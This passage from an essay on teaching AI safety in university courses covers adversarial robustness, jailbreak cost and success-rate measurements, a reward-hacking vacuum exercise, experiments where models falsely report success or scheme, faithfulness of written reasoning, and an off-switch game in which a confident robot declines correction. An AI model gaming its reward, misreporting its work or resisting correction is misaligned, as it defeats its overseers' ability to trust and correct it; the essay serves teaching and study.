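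*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used an approach whose mathematics resembles adversarial training. An adversary chooses the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of what was possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_e \big[V^*(e)-V^\pi(e)\big]$$

$V^\pi(e)$ is the reward that an agent with behavior $\pi$ can expect in level $e$, and $V^*(e)$ is the most any agent could expect there. Regret is the difference between them. Suppose the best possible score in a nearly unwinnable level is 1, and the agent gets 1. In another level, with the coin in the middle, the best possible score is 10 and the agent gets 3. An adversary that minimizes reward would choose the first level, where the agent learns nothing about coins, while one that maximizes regret would choose the second, where the regret is 7.

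A student who understands adversarial training therefore already knows much of the mathematics for this remedy, but not the problem it is meant to solve.

### Are small changes to images a realistic threat?

Gilmer and colleagues, who included Ian Goodfellow, argued that papers on defenses against adversarial examples mostly considered "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Attackers rarely need a change to be invisible. For example, somebody who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automatic copyright filter, but can crop the picture or add a large border because viewers will accept obvious changes as long as they can still watch the fight.

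In other cases, the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Someone who wants to trigger a voice assistant without arousing suspicion can use any recording that sounds innocent. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start from such cases and work out what the attacker can do, instead of assuming that the attacker can only make small changes to an input. They did not apply this criticism to earlier work on spam and malware, which had realistic threat models, or to research with motives other than security.

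That exemption applies to much of the teaching, since the lectures that followed Stanford's used fooling images to show how networks behave. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists security as only one of three common reasons to evaluate defenses. It describes robustness as a separate measure of progress, because a model can beat people on ordinary accuracy and still make mistakes under attack that no person would make.

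A further reply is that the small limit is a minimum requirement. If $S$ is the set of small changes and $T$ is a larger set that contains it, then

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in T}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)$$

A model that fails against small changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, but withstanding small changes may not be enough to stop someone streaming a pirated boxing match. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism therefore still applies to any defense that researchers present as security.

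Some lecturers pass on this warning, which students won't learn if they only complete an exercise in fooling a model. Berkeley's *Lecture 18* (2022) states that models trained against some attacks are still far less robust to attacks they haven't trained against.

### Language models make the problem harder to state

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had almost the opposite complaint about newer research. They argued that the problems now replacing the old image problem are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The old problem may have been artificial, but success was clearly defined, and it still remains largely unsolved. An attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the defender's score was accuracy on a test set.

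Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer to a jailbreak. The attacker has no natural limit either, because a model shouldn't give a dangerous answer to any input, however strange. Text is made of discrete symbols, so gradients help less than they do with pixels, and people still find stronger attacks than automatic searches do. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and its judgment can be wrong. Companies also update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce.

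One counterargument is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because an image classifier has to label guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues replied that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is difficult even to check that a model will never provide it. Another counterargument is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues accepted that demonstrating real vulnerabilities is worthwhile, but thought that small, well-defined problems would advance scientific understanding faster.

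This is a good reason to keep teaching attacks limited to small changes, as a simplified problem that students can fully understand. The gradient, the limit and the automatic score made the topic easy to teach, but language models offer much less of all three. Running PGD on photographs therefore doesn't prepare a student to judge whether a chatbot is secure.

### Does robustness just track capability?

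If models become more robust simply by becoming more capable, robustness may need little attention from safety researchers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether performance on a range of safety benchmarks improves with capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They first gave each language model a capability score. They collected its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put these on a common scale, and combined them with weights $w_j$:

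$$c_i=\sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

$B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s result on test $j$. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of test results that varies most across models. For image models, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet.

They then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. With $n$ models and a difference of $d_i$ between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

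$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two models are swapped with each other and so are the bottom two, then $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, or 80%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

The results for robustness were split. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models tended to be more robust.

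| What the benchmark contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Photographs that image models find hard (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Text questions selected because they fooled earlier models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Language tasks with typos and altered wording (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Similar tasks with stronger attacks (AdvGLUE++) | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks found using gradients | −28.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
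| PGD attacks on photographs | −41.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |

Results on ImageNet-A, which measures one kind of distribution shift, suggest that better image models will largely fix that problem without help from safety researchers. But when Ren and colleagues tested PGD attacks on 63 adversarially trained models, the more accurate models tended to be less robust, which fits the trade-off that students learn about. By this standard, the case for treating adversarial examples as a separate safety problem is stronger than the case for ImageNet-A's hard photographs. However, one dataset can't represent every distribution shift, and ImageNet-A doesn't test whether a model has learned the wrong goal.

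Ren and colleagues were also skeptical of goal misgeneralization. They listed the distinction between robust capabilities and robust alignment among "dubious" intuitive arguments, and found that two popular measures of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability. But those measures record which answers people or other models prefer, not whether a system keeps its goal in a new setting. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that if such problems persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. CoinRun, at least, is a measured case of a system keeping its skill in a new setting but not its goal.

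Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the same study, objected that more capable models are often newer and their developers may have put more work into safety, which would produce a correlation even if capability had no effect. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the models chosen and don't show causes, but defended them as a practical starting point.

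Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that some safety benchmarks were more closely related to capability than to one another. Tests of refusal were an exception, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high refusal score alone may just mean that a model is overcautious. They also found that the scoring method could matter more than the subject. Benchmarks scored by a language model tended to agree with one another even when they were meant to measure different things.

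Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared safety benchmarks for AI agents. The model that did best at not carrying out harmful tasks, with a score of 0.89, did worst at recognizing harmless behavior as harmless, with 0.04. On the benchmark that contains this second test, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and its F1 score, the usual way to combine the two, is

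$$\frac{2\times 0.527\times 1}{0.527+1}=0.690$$

That beats five of the 21 models tested, even though the program can't distinguish safe from unsafe at all. The study also shows that correlations from small samples can mislead. An apparent trade-off between two benchmarks was strong across seven models ($\rho=-0.64$) but disappeared across 18 ($\rho=+0.02$).

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, criticized the field for overlooking what safety engineers in other industries have learned about measuring risk. Students who learn about robustness through a score also need to ask what the score measures.

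### How robust are current models?

The best-protected language models have become much harder to misuse, but protection varies widely and none of them is secure against every attack. The research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models under the same conditions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). The researchers estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. For the weakest model, $58 was enough to develop one that worked in every area tested. They found none for the two strongest models and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost over $14,000.

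FAR.AI said this didn't certify any model as secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two strongest models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported on newer models in November 2026. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which reaches about 50% after 50 attempts at the lower rate and after 12 at the higher one. This is only a rough guide to why average and worst-case security differ, because real attempts aren't independent and a company may block a user who keeps trying.

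Progress seems to come mainly from deliberate work on safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) described two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the first in about 10 minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models, and says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

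In the data that Davies presented, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the relationship was slightly positive. Ren and colleagues found a negative relationship for jailbreaks. Greater capability did not bring a large gain in security in either case.

Newer evaluations also try to avoid rewarding overcaution. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones. It also tests whether refusals hold up under attack.

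### What lecturers say about consequences

Lecturers can give students very different ideas of what the same attack means. A student could leave Stanford's 2015 lecture, or the University of Washington's more recent one with its five slides on the topic, thinking of adversarial examples as a curiosity.

The summary of the 2022 Berkeley lecture is much more serious. *Lecture 18* calls adversarial examples "harmful by definition and continuously evolving against our best defenses" and adds, "It's not a little bug that needs a little patch". It recommends training against expected attacks and testing against unexpected ones.

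Jia's slides give two reasons to care. Under security, Jia lists fooling facial recognition, attacking self-driving cars and getting past content moderation. Under interpretability, Jia asks whether models work the way we think they do. Jia ends by telling students, "If someone wants to break your machine learning model, they probably can".

An elective doesn't necessarily spend more time on consequences. *Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from a course on trustworthy AI, starts with the dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold, then shows chihuahuas that look like muffins. It covers altered road signs and several attacks and defenses. Its last teaching slide returns to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness and doesn't discuss the possible consequences of attacks.

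The Berkeley, USC and trustworthy AI slides all treat the model as something that makes mistakes, either on its own or because of an attacker. None of them describes a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. The 2024 MIT lecture came closer by citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but that paper's section on distribution shift is also mainly about mistakes.

### What students take away

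Slides and syllabi can't show whether this material changes what students know, what they think about AI risk or what they decide to work on. A student may remember the ostrich example but forget why it matters, or may have been interested in safety before taking the course. Kakkad and colleagues found that Carnegie Mellon students were interested in security challenges, but this is weak evidence of a lasting change in attitudes or careers.

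A better test would ask students before and after the lecture to explain a failure they hadn't seen in class, such as the CoinRun agent's. Those who had learned only the technique might just call it a covariate shift, while others might ask what the agent had learned to pursue. Researchers could also compare the careers of students who took the same course before and after it dropped adversarial examples, as the University of Illinois course did between 2021 and 2026. They would have to account for other changes in those years, including the arrival of chatbots, which made AI risk a common topic outside class.

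## Which other alignment topics could enter courses the same way?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, is already entering core courses much as adversarial examples did. Learning from human preferences has also reached some general courses, because developers use it to train chatbots. The easiest topic to add next is probably reward misspecification, where the reward used in training differs from what the designers want. Tests for dangerous or deceptive behavior would take more money and care. Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers and getting systems to accept correction or shutdown are harder topics still to add. Small mathematical versions of both fit into a lecture but leave out most of the problem.

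These judgments are based on the explanations that held up for adversarial examples: familiar mathematics, an existing lecture where the topic fits, an exercise that needs few resources and that other instructors can copy, a surprising result, and instructors who research the topic.

| Topic | Lecture that could hold it | Exercise and cost | Measure of success | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
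| Interpretability | Visualization or language models | Train a small classifier on a model's internal signals; modest computing | Accuracy, or the effect of changing a signal | Why anyone needs to inspect a model |
| Reward misspecification | Reinforcement learning | Robot vacuum problem, solvable by hand; free | Gap between training reward and intended reward | How hard it is to say what one wants in a realistic setting |
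| Learning from human preferences | Training of language models | Fit rewards to a table of comparisons; nearly free | Share of new comparisons predicted correctly | Whose preferences count, and whether raters can judge the answers |
| Evaluation of dangerous or deceptive behavior | Benchmarks and evaluation | Set impossible tasks and count false reports of success; perhaps $50 a group | Rate of bad behavior, with a margin of error | Whether the model behaves differently outside tests |
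| Oversight of more capable systems | Evaluation | Debate about a long sum; a few lines of code | How often a weak judge reaches the right answer | Questions that don't split into checkable steps |
| Accepting correction or shutdown | Reinforcement learning | Off-switch game, solvable by hand; free | When waiting for a person has the highest expected value | Whether real networks resemble the agent in the game |

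### Interpretability as a test case

The University of Washington deep learning course that Krishna and Kusupati taught in 2023 had one lecture on interpretability in spring 2025 and two in winter 2026. Stanford's CS224N, which teaches deep learning through language processing, had a guest lecture on the subject in February 2026. A general course on language models at the University of Chicago included a block of interpretability sessions near the start of its spring 2026 schedule.

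Interpretability also has its own courses. Stanford (2026) first offered CS221M that spring, with five weeks of lectures built around programming notebooks, four weeks of guest lectures and a week of presentations. More than 200 students applied. The instructors added places but could not add more because they were short of staff, project mentors and computing power. Columbia's *LLM Interp and Alignment* (2026) filled 29 of 30 places.

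The subject is teachable because it already had a place in the visualization lecture and its simplest method, probing, needs only logistic regression. A student runs sentences through a language model, records the numbers that one layer produces for each sentence, and trains a classifier on those numbers to predict, say, whether the sentence is true. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the layer contains information about truth, but not that the model uses that information.

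To find out, the student has to intervene, and CS221M emphasizes methods of this kind. One of them is to run the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, copy the signal at one layer from the first run into the second, and see how far the output moves. If $m$ is the model's preference for the first answer over the second, the share of the effect that the copied signal restores is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{second}}}{m_{\text{first}}-m_{\text{second}}}$$

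With scores of 4 on the first prompt, −2 on the second and 2.5 after the copy, the share is 4.5/6, or 75%. Like making fooling images, this experiment uses an already trained network, takes a few lines of code and produces a number.

Grading is manageable too. In Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, the final project counts for 75% of the grade, and students have to reproduce and explain a key figure from a published paper, so graders know what to look for. But each group also has a PhD student or industry researcher as a mentor, which a core course with hundreds of students couldn't easily provide. Northeastern University (2026) relies even more on mentors, in a course whose teams aim to write publishable papers. Because the projects need this much mentoring, the notebooks are likely to spread further.

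Interpretability fits the explanation well so far, and many of its researchers teach. It differs from adversarial examples in 2015 in that AI companies employ many of the specialists. One of CS221M's instructors works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

### Learning from preferences

Explaining how a modern chatbot works requires covering learning from human preferences, which gives the topic an advantage that adversarial examples never had. CS224N has a lecture on post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Georgia Tech's spring 2026 deep learning course had a guest lecture on post-training right after its lectures on reinforcement learning.

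The mathematics is again logistic regression. People compare two answers, A and B, and the developer looks for rewards $r$ that fit their choices:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If people choose A over B three times out of four, then $r_A-r_B=\ln 3\approx 1.10$. Students could fit such rewards to a small table of comparisons in an ordinary homework notebook.

A lecture like this can easily leave out the question of whose preferences the rewards represent. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The rewards would match these choices only if each of the differences $r_A-r_B$, $r_B-r_C$ and $r_C-r_A$ equaled $\ln 2$, but the three differences always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three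 answers the same reward, as it would if the raters were indifferent, even though every rater has a firm ranking.

This would make a good homework question, since it takes a few lines and has a definite answer. The only course here that clearly covers the issue is a graduate one, the University of Pennsylvania's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, which begins with preference cycles and Arrow's theorem. By Arrow's theorem, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) is entirely about learning from demonstrations, preferences and feedback.

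### A 20-minute segment on a wrong reward

Reward misspecification has no widely copied exercise, but one is easy to write. The familiar example below is a robot vacuum that earns a point whenever it collects dirt. It fits into any lecture that has introduced discounted rewards, where a point earned $t$ steps from now counts as $\gamma^t$ points.

The lecturer spends the first five minutes on the setup. The floor is either dirty or clean, and it starts dirty. At each step, the robot can collect the dirt, dump it back on the floor, or wait. The training reward is 1 point for each collection. The owners want a clean floor, which the lecturer scores as 1 point for every step that ends with the floor clean. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

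Students then take seven minutes to work out the total for two ways of behaving.

| Behavior | Training reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collect once, then wait | 1 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Collect, dump, collect, dump, and so on | 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 | 5.26 |

The training reward for dumping is five times the reward for waiting, but the owners get only about half of what they could have had.

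The next five minutes cover what happens when the robot gets better at planning. If it looks only one step ahead, then once the floor is clean, dumping and waiting both earn nothing on the next step. If ties go to waiting, the floor stays clean and the owners' score is 10. A robot that looks two steps ahead finds that dumping and then collecting earns 0.9, so it starts dumping, and the owners' score falls to 5.26. Students should remember that the better planner does worse by the owners' standard, because most of the course suggests that a stronger optimizer gives a better result.

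In the last three minutes, the lecturer can contrast the robot vacuum, which perfectly maximizes a wrong reward, with the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct.

The homework question could have four parts:

1. Show that dumping earns more training reward than waiting for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.
2. The designers subtract $c$ points for each dump. How large must $c$ be to stop the dumping when $\gamma=0.9$?
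3. They set $c=1$. The robot then turns out to be able to shake soil out of a plant pot, which also takes one step. What does it do?
4. Propose a better reward, and describe one way a robot could earn it while leaving the owners worse off.

For part 1, the loop earns $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is always more than 1. With the penalty in part 2, it earns

$$\frac{1-c\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

which is less than 1 only if $c>\gamma$. The penalty must therefore be more than 0.9. A penalty of 0.5 sounds substantial but leaves the loop worth 2.89. In part 3 the robot switches to the plant pot and earns 5.26 again, since the penalty applies only to dumping. Part 4 has many answers. A robot with a reward for every step on which its camera detects no dirt could face the wall, for instance.

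A program can check the numbers in parts 2 and 3. A person has to read part 4, which takes five hours for a class of 300 at one minute per student. The exercise needs no graphics card or paid model.

It is less surprising than Stanford's fooling images, because students see a trick in a toy problem designed to contain it rather than a failure in a real network. A lecturer could recover some of the surprise by giving students a working planner and letting them find the dumping themselves. Nobody has tested whether they would remember the example a year later.

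Related material has already reached some courses, mostly in essay form. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes an introductory AI course with a prompt for students to connect a class experience to concepts such as specification gaming (satisfying the literal objective while defeating its purpose). Another prompt is about the limits of human oversight. Grosz (2026), in *AI Impacts on Post-Secondary Tech Education*, suggested that reinforcement learning courses discuss how the choice of reward for a ride-hailing app might harm particular groups. That is a good discussion question and would pair well with a calculation, because a student who has only done the vacuum problem may think wrong rewards are just bugs.

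### The harder cases

Students can easily look for deceptive behavior in a model, though it is difficult to establish. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course on AI safety, paired its lectures with short student experiments. The October 23 experiment was meant to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead models to lie or scheme. In a smaller version for a core course, students could give a language model a programming task whose tests contradict each other and count how often it reports success anyway.

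The statistics are within reach of any student. If the model makes no false report in 50 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05$$

which is 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean result on a homework-sized test therefore says little about a model that people use millions of times a day. A false report also isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may have made an honest mistake about the code.

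Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so checks that rely on outputs and written reasoning may catch less. The Chicago course has a session on this problem, with readings on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful and whether people can monitor it. Tests for dangerous abilities raise a different problem because no instructor should have a class try to get weapons instructions out of a model. Students would have to use harmless substitutes, such as trying to get a model to reveal a planted password.

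The Pennsylvania course teaches part of the oversight of more capable systems as mathematics, under the heading of AI debate and interactive verification, though the topic sounds too speculative for homework. In a simple example, a powerful system announces the sum of 1,024 numbers to a judge who has time to look up only one of them. The judge asks for the sums of the two halves and checks that they add up to the announced total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and a second system points to it. They then split that half the same way. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge looks it up. The judge always catches a false total if the second system is honest and can do the addition.

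Students could program this in an afternoon and watch a weak judge beat a strong liar. But a question like "Is this drug trial well designed?" may not split into checkable parts the way addition does. A human judge can also fall for a persuasive bad argument, which the judge in the exercise can't. I expect students would come away overconfident in debate unless the lecturer also gave them a case where it fails.

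The Pennsylvania course also covers willingness to accept shutdown, through a problem called the off-switch game. A robot is considering an action that is worth either +10 or −10 to a person, and the robot gives +10 a probability of $p$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait while the person decides. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Then

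$$\text{act}=20p-10,\qquad \text{wait}=10(p-e)$$

If $p$ is 0.6, acting is worth 2, and waiting for a person who never errs is worth 6. When $p$ is at least 0.5, waiting is better than acting exactly when the person's error rate $e$ is below $1-p$. At $p=0.6$, the robot should wait if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at $p=0.99$ that limit falls to 1%. A very confident robot therefore has little reason to accept correction, even if its confidence is misplaced.

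This takes ten minutes and uses only expected values, so it would fit into a reinforcement learning lecture. But the robot in the game is already trying to do what the person wants and is only unsure what that is. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a neural network has this aim, and a student who has solved the game still doesn't know how to build a system that behaves this way. This topic needs a separate course more than the other five do.

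### Objections

These criteria largely favor topics that look like engineering. They predict which topics will spread, and they take little account of a topic's importance. Debate and the off-switch game show that a topic can meet the criteria when courses teach only the part that has a formula. The essay prompts in the introductory AI course show that instructors can also assign work without a numerical answer, at least where they have time to read it.

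Lecture time is a more practical problem. Twenty minutes is about 1% of a course with 24 lectures of 80 minutes, but it is more than Stanford's CS231n now seems to give adversarial examples. One safety topic can push out another, as when Washington's visualization lecture dropped fooling images for newer interpretability methods. But the time can also come from other material. When the Washington course that Krishna and Kusupati once taught added a second interpretability lecture, it cut two older kinds of network for processing sequences from two lectures to one. An instructor can also swap one example for another, which takes almost no extra time. For instance, the robot vacuum could replace another robot in the reinforcement learning lecture.

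The best-supported objection is that a course can teach a technique without its purpose. This already happened with adversarial examples, and *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) describes the same problem across AI teaching, where technical concepts are often taught separately from ethics and policy. The same could happen with interpretability. Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted toward present safety work, such as detecting misaligned behavior that isn't stated in a model's output. A student could learn to train probes without hearing about any of this work. By contrast, UC Berkeley's graduate reading group *AI Interpretability* (2026) starts with what interpretability is for and ends with its role in reducing AI risk.

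A partial remedy is to make the purpose part of the graded work, which is much harder to skip than a closing slide about safety. Part 4 of the vacuum question does this, because a student can't answer it without thinking about what the owners wanted.

Separate courses avoid most of these problems, but they reach fewer people, mainly those who are already interested. At Harvard, 274 people filled out an interest form and 69 took the course, according to the head teaching assistant's *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. A separate course also may not cover alignment in any depth. Simon Fraser University in Canada ran a course on trustworthy deep learning in summer 2026 that was partly adapted from a course on machine learning safety, yet most of its listed topics are attacks, defenses and privacy. Core courses seem suited to introducing a failure to all students, and electives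 to exploring questions that have no short answer.

### What advocates proposed in 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals for changing core courses are about AI ethics or AI in general. The Computing Research Association's *CRA Summit Report on AI Undergraduate and Graduate Education and Research* (2025) describes a July 2025 meeting where academic leaders debated whether to put AI into existing core courses or create new required ones. Many of the experts in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) wanted technical courses to include fairness, privacy and social impact. They also wanted more hands-on work and suggested tournaments and leaderboards, which would suit topics where results can be clearly scored. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) argued for teaching ethics, law and policy throughout technical courses.

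Some evidence suggests that small additions are feasible. *Enhancing University Curricula with Integrated AI Ethics Education* describes modules of one to three weeks that instructors added to seven courses in subjects from art to chemistry. Students reported more confidence in discussing AI ethics, but that doesn't show they became more skilled at it, and the modules didn't cover alignment.

Advocates of AI safety teaching have mostly promoted separate courses, of which Harvard's is the best documented. Its students replicated published safety results. Each group had a budget of about $50 for small projects and up to $500 for final ones, and most spent much less. Barak (2025), who taught the course, wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that the short experiments were going better than expected but that weekly homework was hard to set in such a broad course. Barak also works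 on alignment at OpenAI and acknowledged the potential conflict of interest.

The head teaching assistant urged other universities to run similar courses, but doubted that this one would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and cared less about grades. Its assignments may therefore not work as well in a large core course. The replication projects may be easier to adopt, since students would find a headline figure hard to reproduce but staff could easily check the result. However, AI coding tools may soon make these projects too easy.

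Only 21 of the 69 students answered the staff's own questionnaire, and ChatGPT summarized the answers. Many said the course had refined their understanding of AI safety. Some said they had become more interested in working on it, and others said the course had confirmed an existing interest.

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a less demanding format, a seven-week course with no programming at a Japanese university. Of the 35 students enrolled, 19 answered a survey, and 16 of those said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal for ethics and safety reasoning. That is less than half the class, and students weren't tested before or after the course. Some students asked for more technical content. Tan and colleagues plan to add demonstrations of five to eight minutes in which the instructor shows a failure, for instance with a prompt injection. These demonstrations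 would fit into a core course without changes.

Money is available for such work. In a comment on the Harvard account, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, invited faculty and graduate students to run versions of the course and said help with administrative costs might be available. The funder's *Course Development Grants* lists about $30,000 to $50,000 as a typical total for a mid-career academic who needs summer salary or relief from other teaching. Applications are accepted on a rolling basis. A 20-minute segment needs far less. If the history of Stanford's homework is any guide, a few thousand dollars for a tested notebook with an automatic grader might do more for core courses than another seminar.

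Students also learn this material outside the curriculum. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group at MIT, covers reward misspecification and assigns no work between meetings. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues reported that their student group had placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in a year. Students choose to join these groups, so the results don't show how a lecture would affect a student who had never thought about the subject.

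The closest precedent for inserting an alignment topic into a course is a lecture on AI safety planned for a required introductory course for more than 50 new graduate students in AI. The lecture could last up to an hour and a half and was one of at most ten in the course. In *Ideas for topics, points, or resources that would be especially valuable*, the lecturer asked for suggestions on what to include. The stated aim was that students should at least be able to have an informed conversation about the subject.
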